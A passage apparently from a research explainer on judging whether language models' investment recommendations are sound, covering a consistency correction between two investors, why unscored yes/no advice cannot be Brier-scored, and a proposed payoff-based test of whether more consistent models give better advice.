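Under the original answers, the two investors receive opposite advice; after the correction, both are advised to decline. The correction costs the first investor an average of $10 if the evidence supports 0.65, and saves that investor an average of $20 if it supports 0.50. Either way, the two investors are now treated equally, which a bank may value for its own sake. But only comparing many such forecasts with the retailer's results can show whether the correction improves investors' returns.

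When advice doesn't rest on a stated forecast, no outcome can be used to score it. A sound investment with a 60% chance of success still fails 40% of the time, and whether the risk was worth taking depends on the client. Researchers therefore can't calculate a Brier score for "yes", "no" or "uncertain", or find out whether models that give steadier recommendations give better ones. The forecasting results are a weak substitute because the complement pair is the most similar to a gain and loss pair, and complement checks were an unreliable guide to accuracy even for forecasts.

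A researcher could test this more directly by writing prompts that include every payoff and probability and specify that the client cares only about average profit. The researcher could then calculate the best choice and how many dollars each piece of bad advice would cost the client. Comparing those costs with how often each model's recommendation changes between wordings would show whether more consistent models give better advice, at least to clients with that aim.
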